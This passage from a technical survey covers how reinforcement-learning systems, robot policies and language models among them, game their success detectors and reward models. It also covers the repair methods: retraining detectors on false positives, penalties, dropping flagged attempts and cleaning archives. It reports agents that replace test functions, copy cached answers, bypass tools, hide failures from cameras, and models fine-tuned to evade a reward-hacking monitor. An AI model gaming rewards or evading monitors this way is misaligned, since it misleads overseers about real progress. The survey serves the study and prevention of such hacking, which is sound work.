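Those two figures are not good evidence for altered inputs. Shihab and colleagues had already reported the same figures for their six detectors, and neither paper describes any of those detectors as testing altered copies. The two detectors that contributed most compare the training reward with the true reward, which requires ground truth, and self-proposed tasks have none. Precision would also be lower for a rare exploit. The figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 6%, so if 2% of episodes contained exploits instead of 21%, only about a fifth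 of the flags would be correct.

The language-model experiments tested the idea more directly, on 1,200 labelled outputs. The full system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, was 0.734. Removing the altered copies lowered it to 0.694, so they helped modestly. Flagging disagreement between reward models scored 0.687. The headline precision and recall of 74.2% and 78.6% match the results for summaries judged by GPT-4, while another table lists 71.7% and 75.2% across all tasks.

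The stress test is much less effective against exploits that don't depend on format. It caught only 11% to 18% of outputs containing confident falsehoods, flattery or invented citations. Tracking the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores caught 67% to 71% of them, but that requires new human labels. When Akter and colleagues fine-tuned models with a description of the test and told them to evade it, precision fell to 65.9% and recall to 68.7%.

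A simulator can make both kinds of change to a success detector's input. Changing the lighting or camera angle shouldn't change the verdict as long as the relevant objects stay visible. Taking an object out of the bin and leaning it against the side should turn a success into a failure. *CriticHack* also alters the recorded scene for its re-rendered reward, but it does this to correct the reward instead of flagging the attempt. The alterations need checking too. In the language tests, the false-alarm rate was 18.3% for format changes that failed the automatic check for preserved meaning and 6.2% for the rest.

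Changes that undo the task are especially useful because the simulator supplies the ground truth for the altered scene. If all three detectors still accept the attempt after the object has left the bin, they share a blind spot that comparing their verdicts on the original recording could not have revealed. The test covers only the failures that someone thinks to stage, so it works best with kinds of failure that reviewers have already seen in the policy's own attempts.

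## Retraining the detector on false positives the agent finds

When a reviewer confirms that the detector accepted a failure, the recording is the kind of example the detector's training data lacked. Engineers can add it as a negative and retrain the detector, so that the policy stops earning reward for that failure. Unlike hard negatives staged before training, these examples don't require anyone to guess what the policy will get wrong. But retraining the detector also changes the reward, and further training will push the policy towards whatever the new version accepts by mistake.

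### The retraining loop

1. Freeze the policy and collect fresh claimed completions from it.
2. Pick out the suspicious ones, such as those with high scores or disagreement flags, and have people or a verifier label them.
3. Add the confirmed false positives to the detector's training data as negatives, and the real completions that turned up in the same review as positives.
4. Retrain the detector.
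5. Test the new version on regression sets, which are fixed collections of labelled attempts that every version has to judge correctly.
6. Deploy the new version under its own number, and store that number with every verdict it gives.
7. Continue training the policy, then start again.

The positives in step 3 are easy to forget. A detector retrained on many new pictures of debris leaning against a bin, but no new ones of debris inside a bin, may learn to reject anything near a bin. The labels should come only from tasks set aside for repair. If the detector is a prompted model or code, "retraining" means rewriting the prompt or the function, and the same tests apply.

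A small version of this loop is common in robotics before the policy starts training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains a yes/no image classifier for each task. An operator steers the robot by remote control for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, then collects more wherever the classifier gives false positives or false negatives. The finished classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate on evaluation data, and policies trained with them reached 100% success on tasks such as inserting a memory module.

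The researchers don't report how many extra examples they needed or how much those examples helped. The policy also had less chance to exploit their classifiers than it would in an unsupervised run, because an operator could take over whenever it got stuck or went somewhere undesirable.

### Treating every visited state as a failure

The easiest source of negatives is the policy itself. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE), by Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), the user supplies only examples of successful outcomes. The system runs the policy, trains a classifier to tell the user's examples from the states the policy just visited, updates the policy using the classifier's output as reward, and repeats. If the policy reaches a state that the classifier mistakes for a success, that state becomes a negative in the next round without anyone having to notice the mistake. In their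 paper on *SERL*, a software package for training robots, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) compare this method to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

The obvious problem is that a policy that is learning the task also visits states where the task is done, and VICE labels those as failures too. If the classifier sees the user's examples and the policy's states in equal numbers, its ideal output for a state $x$ is

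$$D(x) = \frac{p_E(x)}{p_E(x) + p_\pi(x)}$$

where $p_E$ and $p_\pi$ are the densities of the examples and of the policy's states. Suppose a share $s$ of the policy's states are successes that look just like the examples. Then $D = 1/(1+s)$ on every success. That is close to 1 at the start of training, 0.8 when a quarter of the states are successes, and 0.5 when all of them are. A detector with a threshold of 0.8 would therefore begin to reject every real completion just as the policy became competent.

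VICE has a partial answer. Its classifier has the form

$$D_\theta(x,a) = \frac{p_\theta(x,a)}{p_\theta(x,a) + \pi(a \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the policy's own probability of taking action $a$. The reward comes from $p_\theta$ and not from $D_\theta$, so it can stay high on real successes even when the classifier can no longer tell the policy from the examples. This holds in theory, once the procedure has converged. In practice it took a lot of examples. According to later work from the same group, VICE usually needed about 50,000 images of successful outcomes when it learned from images.

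### Asking about the state with the highest score

That later paper, *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), replaces most of those examples with questions to a person. In the simpler of its two methods, reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), the robot periodically shows the user one image and asks whether the task is done. The image shows the state with the highest predicted probability of success since the last question. The system then adds the answer to the training data and fine-tunes the classifier.

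A more common choice is the state the classifier is least sure about. Singh and colleagues found that this didn't work very well, but they give no figures for the comparison. They explain that the classifier has to stop giving high scores to failures but doesn't have to be right everywhere, and that only a high-scoring state can be a false positive.

RAQ's reward is the logarithm of the predicted probability of success, so a state scored at 0.5 gets −0.69 and one scored at 0.99 gets −0.01. Training therefore moves the policy towards the second state. If that state is a failure, labelling it correctly removes an exploit the policy is already learning, whereas labelling the uncertain state mostly refines the detector's decision boundary in a region the policy is leaving. Uncertain states are also usually failures, and the robot already has many examples of those.

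Asking about the attempts Robometer scored highest would also have quickly exposed the exploit on *CriticHack*'s drawer task, because most of them were on the wrong drawer.

The highest-score rule suits a reward that keeps rising with the score. With a threshold, a false positive scored at 0.96 gets the same reward as a real completion scored at 0.99, so the rule could keep selecting real completions while an exploit scores just above the threshold. Reviewers of a thresholded detector should also sample from the rest of what it accepts.

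Singh and colleagues' second method, VICE-RAQ, uses every visited state as a negative and asks the user the same questions. If the user answers yes, the state joins the positive examples; a no changes nothing, because the state is already a negative. In this combined method, the user's answers therefore supply new real completions to offset the ones VICE labels as failures, rather than removing false positives, which VICE already does.

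The researchers compared the methods on a real robot arm, starting from 80 images of success per task. Success rates are over 10 trials, and only the two methods with "RAQ" in their name asked questions:

| Task | Training time | Questions | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
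| Put a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the classifiers were small networks, each trained from scratch for one task. Ten successes in ten trials are also compatible with a true success rate of about 72%. The simulated experiments, with five random seeds per method, support the same conclusion. On a door-opening task, VICE-RAQ succeeded nearly every time with every seed, while RAQ and VICE each failed with some seeds. Singh and colleagues report only how well the policies did, so we can't tell how any classifier's precision changed during training.

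Answering 50 questions is manageable for one task, but a run with 1,000 self-proposed tasks would need 50,000 answers. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, which arises because their classifier learns nothing from one task that helps it with the next.

### Treating the policy's attempts as unlabelled

A detector can learn from the policy's attempts as unlabeled data instead of treating them all as failures. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) addresses a problem in adversarial imitation learning, which rewards a policy when a classifier can't distinguish its behavior from an expert's demonstrations. As the policy improves, some of its attempts succeed, which leaves fewer relevant differences between the attempts and the demonstrations. The classifier can then rely on irrelevant differences, such as the lighting.

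Xu and Denil treat the attempts as a mixture in which an unknown share $\eta$ are successes. Let $R(x)$ be the detector's probability of success. If successes among the attempts look like the demonstrations, the average loss on all attempts is $\eta$ times the loss on successes plus $(1-\eta)$ times the loss on failures. Subtracting the first part leaves the loss on failures, even though nobody has labelled any:

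$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}[-\log(1-R)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[-\log(1-R)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[-\log(1-R)]$$

The first term on the right pushes down the scores of everything the policy does, as VICE would. The second roughly restores the scores that hidden successes should have kept. A large network can drive the difference between the two terms below zero, which is impossible for a real loss, so the method also stops it from falling much below zero.

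They tested an ordinary detector and their own on two fixed sets, held-out demonstrations and held-out failures, while a simulated arm learned to lift an object. Both detectors rejected the failures throughout training, but the ordinary one accepted fewer and fewer of the demonstrations, while theirs continued to accept all of them. A regression set containing only failures would not have revealed this decline.

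The method's results depend on $\eta$. In the lifting task, a low value led the detector to reject almost everything, a high value led it to accept almost everything, and 0.5 worked best. The true share of successes rises as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept $\eta$ fixed, and *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also set it to 0.5 throughout. If only 5% of attempts succeed, setting $\eta$ to 0.5 overstates the share tenfold, and the detector will probably keep many of its false positives.

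Open-ended training makes $\eta$, the share of successes, harder to set because it differs between task families and changes whenever the task setter switches to new tasks. Xu and Denil suggest keeping a running estimate. An engineer could set $\eta$ separately for each family using the estimate of the true success rate that spot checks and seeded tasks already provide, though neither paper tries this. The method also needs some examples of success for each task, which a newly invented task doesn't have.

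Xu and Denil also use this idea to learn where an existing reward model is reliable. A classifier compares the policy's states with those in the reward model's training data, and the system gives no reward when they look too different. Without this filter, one simulated arm dropped the object and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and another hid all the objects from the camera. With the filter, the reward stopped as soon as the gripper left the camera's view. Taking the minimum of several reward models didn't prevent exploitation on a walking task, because none of them was reliable there. The labelled data in these experiments covered everything from random movement to expert performance, but on a new task that the agent proposes for itself, a real completion can look as unfamiliar as an exploit.

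### Updating the detector while the robot trains

*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026) is the most carefully guarded recent version of the retraining loop. An operator supervises a real robot while it trains, and the lighting changes partway through, which a fixed image classifier handles badly. The episode ends and the policy receives a reward when the operator confirms success or the classifier's score stays above 0.95 for two frames in a row.

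The classifier keeps learning during the run, under these rules:

- Only the operator's confirmations count as positives. Every other frame is a provisional negative, including frames that the classifier itself accepted, so a false positive can never become evidence for itself.
- Each update uses five negatives per positive, and a penalty discourages the new version from drifting far from the original classifier.
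- A new version must score above 92% balanced accuracy on a quarter of the labels, which the system holds out from training.
- If it passes, the weights of the deployed classifier move a tenth of the way towards it.
- Rewards that the system has already stored stay as they are.

When the robot pushed candy, the classifier's agreement with the operator's confirmations began near 95%, dipped after each of two scene changes and ended at about 96%. The original classifier, left unchanged, fell to about 46%. When the robot had to stow a medicine box, agreement dropped to about 65% after one change and ended at about 91%, compared with about 40% for the original.

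These figures are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because the researchers took the test frames from the accumulated store of labels, not from a later period, and counted as failures any successes the operator hadn't confirmed. The effect on the policy is better evidence. Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded on 93% of candy trials and 73% of medicine-box trials, compared with 70% and 47% without the updating classifier. Each of these results comes from a single selected policy, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

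The researchers are open about the main weakness, a bias towards missing real successes. If $q(x)$ is the chance that the operator confirms a success that looks like $x$, then

$$\Pr(\text{confirmed} \mid x) = q(x)\,\Pr(\text{success} \mid x)$$

The classifier learns the left-hand side, which is the probability that a frame shows a success and an operator confirms it. If $q$ were constant, the classifier would lower every success probability by the same factor and still rank attempts correctly. But suppose operators confirm 90% of successes in good light and 30% in dim light. A well-lit frame with a 50% chance of showing a success would then score 0.45, above a dim frame with a 90% chance, which would score 0.27.

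This bias may also grow as the classifier improves. The control system runs at 10 frames per second, so two frames take a fifth of a second, and a good classifier can end the episode before the operator reacts. The researchers say that successes the classifier detects first are among those that end up as negatives. The held-out test can't reveal the problem, because its labels have the same bias.

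A classifier can pass the test of 92% balanced accuracy and still have low precision. One that accepted 93% of successes and 7% of failures would pass, but if 5% of attempts succeeded, its precision would be about 41%. The deployed rule is stricter, since it requires a score of 0.95 twice in a row. The reward also comes from a different version of the classifier than the one tested. That version averages the weights of two networks, which can produce classifications that neither network would give. Testing the averaged classifier itself would be safer.

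### How repairs fail

The most likely side effect of collecting negatives automatically is that the detector labels real successes as failures. The way to test for this is to use a fixed set of successes that never enters training, as Xu and Denil did. The set also needs recent successes by the current policy, because the policy may complete the task in ways that no demonstration shows. If a new version of the detector accepts fewer of these successes than the old one, it has traded recall for precision.

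A detector can also forget earlier exploits. Once it stops rewarding a failure, the policy stops producing it, and new negative examples no longer include it. The original form of VICE is especially prone to forgetting because it draws its negatives from the current policy. Sampling from a large replay buffer, as VICE-RAQ does, keeps old exploits in the data for longer. The regression test runs each new version of the detector on confirmed false positives, with a separate result for each exploitable failure class. If a new version rejects all 30 recordings of an exploit, its acceptance rate for that class could still be as high as about 10%.

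Old recordings show only one way of committing the exploit. If an earlier checkpoint of the policy learned the exploit, engineers can rerun that checkpoint from new starting conditions to get examples that no version of the detector has seen.

Many robot-learning methods store each step with its reward in a replay buffer and learn from it many times, so a false positive keeps training the policy even after the detector has been retrained to reject it. RAQ avoids this by recomputing the reward whenever it draws a step from the buffer. EvoHIL keeps the old rewards so that the policy learns from a stable history. Its buffer holds 200,000 steps, and the two runs with changing scenes lasted only 40,000 and 100,000, so early mistakes probably stayed in the buffer until the runs ended.

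Recomputing the reward may not be enough. In EvoHIL and similar systems, the learner estimates the value of an action from a target of the form

$$y = r + \gamma(1-d)\,Q(x', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards, $d$ is 1 if the episode ended, and $Q(x', a')$ is the estimated value of the next step. A false positive sets both $r$ and $d$ to 1. If an engineer corrects only $r$, the target becomes zero, and the policy learns that the position was worthless even if it was a moment away from success. Both values need correcting. The regression test is to rescore a random sample of stored claims with the current detector and count how many verdicts change. Version numbers then show which stretch of the run they came from. The original verdicts should stay on file, in case the new version turns out to be the one that is wrong.

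Changing the reward can itself destabilize learning, because the policy's value estimates were learned under the old reward. EvoHIL deploys new detector weights gradually, which makes the change less abrupt but delays the repair. If each accepted update moves the deployed weights a tenth of the remaining distance to a fixed target, they need seven updates to get halfway, and the policy may keep earning reward for the exploit in the meantime. There is no standard test for how much change a policy can tolerate, but engineers can at least run the old and new detectors on the same recent attempts and record how many verdicts differ. If the pass rate falls from 60% to 40% on deployment while the old detector still passes 60% of the same attempts, the drop comes from the stricter detector rather than a worse policy.

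Frequent updates also make auditing harder. If the detector changes every few minutes, no version lasts long enough for reviewers to check a useful number of its detections. Holding each version fixed between scheduled reviews avoids this.

The remaining failure is a new exploit that appears after a repair. A regression set can't catch it because the set's recordings all come from known exploits. The closest thing to a test is to train a disposable copy of the policy against the new detector before deploying that detector, and have people review the episodes it accepts. One copy isn't enough if the result depends on the random seed. If half of all runs would find a given exploit, three copies would all miss it about one time in eight.

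### Training the detector and the policy against each other

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds this search for exploits into a method for language models. It trains a "Hacker" policy to find weaknesses in a reward model, and an "Auditor" to recognise the resulting responses from the reward model's internal activations. The reward model is frozen at this stage, so the weaknesses the Hacker finds all belong to one known version.

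They also found that exploitation spreads between domains. A Hacker trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic, although it wasn't rewarded for that, and an Auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. If the same is true of agents in simulators, an exploit in one task family is a reason to check families where none had been found, and negatives from one family may help the detector in another. Nobody has shown this for success detectors that take video as input.

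*Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and the reward model together and reports better results than with either a rule-based or a model-based reward alone. Its reward model compares each response with a reference answer, which self-proposed tasks don't have, and its updates depend on other language models. The result is therefore evidence that updating the reward model during training can help when a source outside the training loop provides the right answer.

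Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues report less encouraging evidence in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026). They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write counselling replies and short stories, using reward models that predict human preferences, and measured real quality with external benchmarks. When they used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while quality peaked and then fell. By the end of training, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

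Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and adds penalties to it. Every five training steps, a second language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty each time, and a smaller model then checks every response for all the active penalties. These are the benchmark scores:

| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | End of training |
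|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The most direct test of the loop this section began with, among these studies, is a side experiment by Baldo and colleagues. They retrained the reward model once on the habits that Dynalize had discovered, but training on the new reward model still led to reward hacking. Adding the evolving penalties to the new model still improved performance. One round of retraining may achieve more in a simulator, because a preference model for open-ended writing has many more ways to be wrong than a detector that checks whether a drawer is open.

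An engineer can also add penalties to a success detector as vetoes, which are separate checks that each reject a specific exploit. For example, if the policy has learned to lean debris against the bin, a veto can reject that behavior. A veto can only remove acceptances, so it can't reopen an old exploit, whereas retraining may change any of the detector's verdicts. A veto can still reject real completions, so it should be tested on the regression set of successes. It should also stay in place after the policy stops triggering it. Dynalize drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it, which saves effort, but the habit may return once the penalty is gone.

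### Whether the loop settles while tasks keep changing

None of these studies shows that repeated repair converges when the tasks change. The theory behind VICE describes a fixed task at convergence. VICE-RAQ and Xu and Denil's method learned one task at a time. EvoHIL changed the lighting but not the task, and its classifier took longer to recover on the more cluttered of the two tasks. Dynalize also kept to one kind of task, but still found 20 habits worth penalizing in 200 steps of counselling training. Its list of active penalties tended to grow because the most common habits never fully disappeared.

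A simple model shows why convergence may be the wrong thing to expect. Suppose new tasks add $a$ exploitable failure classes per round, and reviewers find and repair a share $b$ of those that are open. The number of open classes then follows

$$n_{t+1} = (1-b)\,n_t + a$$

and settles at $a/b$. With two new classes per round and a quarter of the open ones repaired, eight remain open indefinitely, even if every repair is perfect. If half of all repairs create or reopen another exploit, the number doubles to 16. It falls to zero only if the task setter stops producing tasks that fool the detector in new ways.

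The model leaves out how much each exploit is used, which matters more for precision than the number of exploits. But it is a reason to record how many new failure classes each round of review finds and which task families they come from. If the rate stays the same and the new classes come from recently added families, more retraining on the old families won't help much. The engineer would have to review new families sooner, or slow down the task setter until the reviews catch up.

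## Running the checks together and responding when precision falls

Spot checks, seeded tasks and disagreement flags each miss something, so an engineer needs all of them on one schedule, with the response to each result decided in advance. The run in this section is invented. A robot practises household tasks in a simulator, and a round ends when the success detector has accepted 10,000 attempts. The engineer then freezes the policy and the detector and has people review 300 of the claims:

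- 150 from a random sample, which gives the estimate of precision.
- 100 targeted claims, mostly high scorers, near-identical attempts and tasks whose pass rate has jumped.
- 50 claims with disagreement flags from two extra detectors that play no part in the reward.

Each round also includes 1,000 attempts at seeded tasks, where an exact check records whether the detector was right.

Here are two rounds:

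| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at self-proposed tasks | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Pass rate | 40% | 50% |
| False in the random sample | 15 of 150 | 33 of 150 |
| Estimated precision (95% interval) | 90% (84% to 94%) | 78% (71% to 84%) |
| False in the targeted sample | 22 of 100 | 51 of 100 |
| False among the flagged claims reviewed | 18 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Claims with a disagreement flag | 8% | 7% |
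| Seeded tasks: real successes accepted | 360 of 400 | 405 of 450 |
| Seeded tasks: failures accepted | 36 of 600 | 99 of 550 |

Round 1 is healthy. In round 2 the pass rate is ten points higher, but the share of attempts that are real, accepted completions only went from 36% to 39%, and the intervals are wide enough that it may not have risen at all.

### Is the fall real, and where is it?

If precision hadn't changed, the best estimate of the false share in both rounds would be 48 out of 300, or 16%. The standard error of the difference between two samples of 150 would then be

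$$\sqrt{0.16 \times 0.84 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{150} + \tfrac{1}{150}\right)} \approx 0.042$$

The fall of 12 points is 2.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about once in 400 comparisons. The engineer makes this comparison every round, so the test should be strict. A 5% false-alarm rate per comparison would produce an average of one false alarm in a healthy run of 20 rounds, while a 1% rate would produce one in every five such runs.

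With 150 randomly sampled reviews, a test at the strict 1% level has only about a 70% chance of detecting a rise in false claims from 10% to 22%. Putting all 300 reviews in the random sample would raise that chance to about 95%, but would leave no reviews for hunting exploits. Pooling two consecutive rounds recovers most of the sensitivity but delays detection by one round.

Splitting the random sample by task family shows where the trouble is:

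| Task family | Claims, round 1 | False in sample | Claims, round 2 | False in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object on a surface | 3,500 | 5 of 52 | 3,000 | 5 of 45 |
| Put an object in a container | 1,500 | 3 of 23 | 3,000 | 21 of 45 |
| Open or close something | 3,000 | 4 of 45 | 2,500 | 4 of 38 |
| Stack objects | 2,000 | 3 of 30 | 1,500 | 3 of 22 |

The share of false claims in the container family rose from 13% to 47%. If the underlying error rate had not changed, a rise that large would have a probability of about 0.5%, or about 2% after allowing for the four families the engineer looked at. The changed mix of tasks explains almost none of the overall fall in precision. With round 1's error rates and round 2's mix, 10.5% of claims would have been false.

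The detector also does worse on the seeded container tasks, where it now accepts 68 of 130 failures, up from 9 of 130. Those tasks haven't become harder, so the policy must be failing in a different way. The targeted reviews show that the robot has learned to lean objects against the far side of a container, where the camera can't see the gap. All three detectors use that camera, so the number of disagreement flags barely changed.

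### Responses, from cheapest to most expensive

The engineer should write the triggers down before the run starts, because once a run has produced an exciting pass rate, it's easy to find a reason to dismiss a fall in precision. The values below are examples and would need adjusting to how much harm a false completion would do in a given project.

| Response | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Hold back the affected tasks | One family's false share rises significantly (5% level, after allowing for the number of families), or its pass rate jumps by 20 points |
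| Raise the threshold | On labelled repair tasks, a stricter threshold restores the old precision and still accepts 80% of real completions |
| Repair the detector | Reviewers confirm the same kind of failure in at least 10 claims, and no acceptable threshold removes it |
| Rescore stored attempts | Any change to the detector or its threshold |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | A full round after the repair, the failure still makes up over 5% of attempts in its family, or real success on seeded tasks is below what an earlier checkpoint achieved |
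| Stop the run | Precision is below 70% for two rounds, the same failure returns after two repairs, or reviewers and exact checks contradict each other on seeded tasks |

Holding back tasks does little harm, so the trigger for it can be loose. In the invented run, the container family's pass rate rose from 30% to 60%, which would have paused those tasks before anyone reviewed a claim. Nothing from the family would then have entered the archive or the training data until reviewers had looked at it.

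*SimHack* (2026) gives some evidence that targeting particular tasks works. Its method uses a few reference training runs to predict when a language model will start to exploit its reward in coding tasks, and identifies the training prompts that contribute most. In later runs, acting on these predictions delayed the exploit and improved real performance. A delay is useful if it gives reviewers another round to find the cause.

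Raising the threshold wouldn't help in the invented run, because leaning objects score as high as objects inside the container. The engineer instead repairs the detector, using labels from tasks set aside for that purpose. The new version should have to pass a test whose standard was also fixed beforehand. In *SearchArt* (2026), a report on training search agents, a revised auditing procedure replaces the old one only if it catches at least 95% of known exploits, wrongly flags under 5% of clean attempts, scores above 90% on a combined accuracy measure and does at most one percentage point worse than the last stable version. The last condition limits how much a single revision can lose, but small losses could still add up, so the engineer should also compare each new version with the original.

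Rescoring shows how much of the earlier progress was false, but only for behaviour the recordings contain. Rerunning the policy with the loophole closed can reveal more. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that found cached results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on one set of contract-analysis tasks, but the same skill scored 68.1% in a clean environment without tools. Across six sets of tasks, every exploited run scored 100% while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%, so the exploit also hid which skills were weak.

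### Choosing a checkpoint to return to

A repaired detector no longer rewards the exploit, but the policy may have lost real skills while learning it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends stopping training when the reward keeps rising but the model's win rate against its starting version has stalled for 200 steps or more. It then recommends returning to the last clean checkpoint, doubling the penalty on moving away from the initial policy, and adding the exploit to the reward model's negative examples. This is practical advice, not an experimental result, and there seems to be no published test of whether returning to a checkpoint works better than repairing the detector and continuing.

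The last clean checkpoint can be hard to identify. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built training runs in which a language model's judge had one known bias, so they could tell when the model began to exploit it. They gave an AI agent the training logs but not the judge's internals. The agent compared early outputs with late ones, guessed what had changed, measured how common the change was and narrowed down the range of steps in which it began. The agent found all six exploits, while monitors that read each output in isolation missed three.

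The estimates from its best version were off by 4 to 82 steps. Four of the six were late, so an engineer who went back to the estimated step would usually have restored a policy that was already exploiting the judge. The reference starting points are also approximate. For the run with the 82-step error, reasonable definitions put the start of exploitation anywhere from step 301 to step 443.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) gives another reason to go back further. It examines what a language model learns from training on a flawed reward before any exploit is visible, and describes a learned ability to assess whether an answer is correct and predict whether it will be rewarded. A policy with that ability could pass every spot check and still take up a new exploit quickly. Nobody has shown the same for robots, but going back a few extra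 checkpoints requires only some repeated training.

### Cleaning the archive

A policy can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but the archive still holds tasks that the old detector marked as solved. Cleaning it is only practical if each entry records the attempt, the detector version, the tasks it was built from and the policy that training started from. The engineer can then work through it in this order:

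1. Re-judge every stored completion in the affected family with the repaired detector, starting well before the estimated start of the exploit. Have people check a sample of the reversals.
2. Mark each overturned task as unresolved. Marking it as failed would tell the task setter that the policy can't do it, which nobody has established.
3. Follow the links to every task built on an overturned one, and then to the tasks built on those. Re-judge each one on its own record.
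4. Keep a later task if its own completion was real, even if its parent's wasn't. If its training started from a policy that had practised the exploit, put it on the list for targeted review.
5. Remove the overturned attempts from any data that will train another model.

Step 1 needs human checks because the repaired detector makes mistakes too. The container family had about 3,000 claims in round 2, of which perhaps 1,400 were false. If the repaired detector rejects 90% of the false claims and keeps 90% of the 1,600 real ones, it overturns 1,420 claims, including 160 real ones. About 9% of the claims left in the archive are still false, which is close to the healthy level in round 1.

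Exploits may cluster by task. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model for office work, describes an audit of 4,352 recorded attempts that confirmed only four exploits, all from repeated attempts at the same task. When one pass turns out to be false, the other attempts at that task are therefore worth checking. Choosing training tasks by pass rate can also reinforce exploits, according to the same report. A task that requires an invalid tool is impossible as intended, but the agent may still pass sometimes by bypassing the tool and reading the database behind it. Selecting by pass rate then keeps the task because it appears suitably difficult, and training reinforces the bypass.

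Step 5 matters because bad data from a run can affect models trained later. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the AI safety research institute MIRI, OpenAI once trained a model with a reward meant to give it a "nerdy" personality. The reward happened to favour outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then used outputs from the trained models to fine-tune new ones, and several models ended up mentioning goblins excessively.

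### Dropping, zeroing or penalizing a flagged attempt

While training continues, the engineer also has to decide what a flagged attempt should teach the policy. Many current systems have the policy try each task several times and reinforce an attempt according to its advantage, meaning its reward minus the group's average. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains two real completions, two false ones that a flag has caught and four ordinary failures. Success pays 1, and the penalty option changes a flagged attempt's reward to −1. The advantages are:

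| Treatment | Real completion | Flagged attempt | Ordinary failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Drop it from the group | +0.67 | none | −0.33 |
| Give it zero reward | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Penalize it | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

Large training runs have used both of the milder treatments. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), on a model for command-line work, describes excluding confirmed exploits from training and flagging suspicious cases for review. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi gave confirmed exploits zero reward and then recomputed the group's average. Recomputing matters because with the old average of 0.50, real completions would get only +0.50, and training would push down the group as a whole.

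Xiaomi reports that confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. With about 25,000 attempts per update, that could still mean several hundred exploits per update, and the figure leaves out any that the grader failed to confirm. Xiaomi had also removed leaked solutions from the environments beforehand and had an agent search for more until it found none, so the low rate can't be attributed entirely to giving exploits zero reward.

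A penalty discourages caught exploits most strongly, but it can also teach the policy to evade the flag if the flag misses some exploits. Suppose the policy can't yet do a task, and its eight attempts include one exploit the flag catches, one it misses, and six ordinary failures. The missed exploit gets a large positive advantage under every treatment (+0.86, +0.88 or +1.00). With the penalty, the caught exploit also gets −1.00, so training strongly favours whatever distinguishes the missed exploit from the caught one, which may be only the detail that fooled the flag. Dropping the caught exploit removes this comparison, although the missed one is still rewarded.

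### What happened when researchers tried it

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested these treatments on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, using mostly medium and hard programming problems. The training environment had a loophole that let the model replace the function that tests its answer. They trained ten copies of the model for each setting and counted a run as reward hacking if exploits came to outnumber correct answers or if correct answers nearly disappeared. Without any intervention, all ten runs ended in reward hacking.

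Wong and colleagues used two kinds of monitor to detect exploits, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a much larger language model acting as a judge. When they simply penalized whatever the monitor flagged, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the trained models solved far fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole.

A smaller benchmark that preceded the paper, with the same loophole, three runs per method and half as many training steps, had made penalties look better:

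| Monitor | Penalize | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | About 0% of test answers exploited the loophole | 0.9% |
| Probe | No runs hacked | 1 of 3 runs hacked |
| Language model judge | Some protection, despite low accuracy | 2 of 3 runs hacked |

Untreated models in that benchmark exploited the loophole in about 79% of test answers. Combining a penalty with a monitor that was right 90% of the time reduced this to 15% on average, and hacking emerged in one of three runs. Dropping flagged attempts instead preserved about 2 points more programming skill at equal monitor accuracy. But in one run the probe discarded more than half of the attempts, so the few exploits it missed dominated the rest, and hacking took over.

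Much of the difference between the two sets of probe results probably comes from training data. The earlier probe was trained on examples of this loophole, and the later one on other kinds of exploit. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on outputs from their own hacked runs, it suppressed hacking again. That's encouraging for repairing detectors with the policy's own failures, but this kind of repair only works for failures somebody has already found.

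Accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well a monitor would work. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The simulated monitors' errors were random, so they had no pattern for the model to learn.

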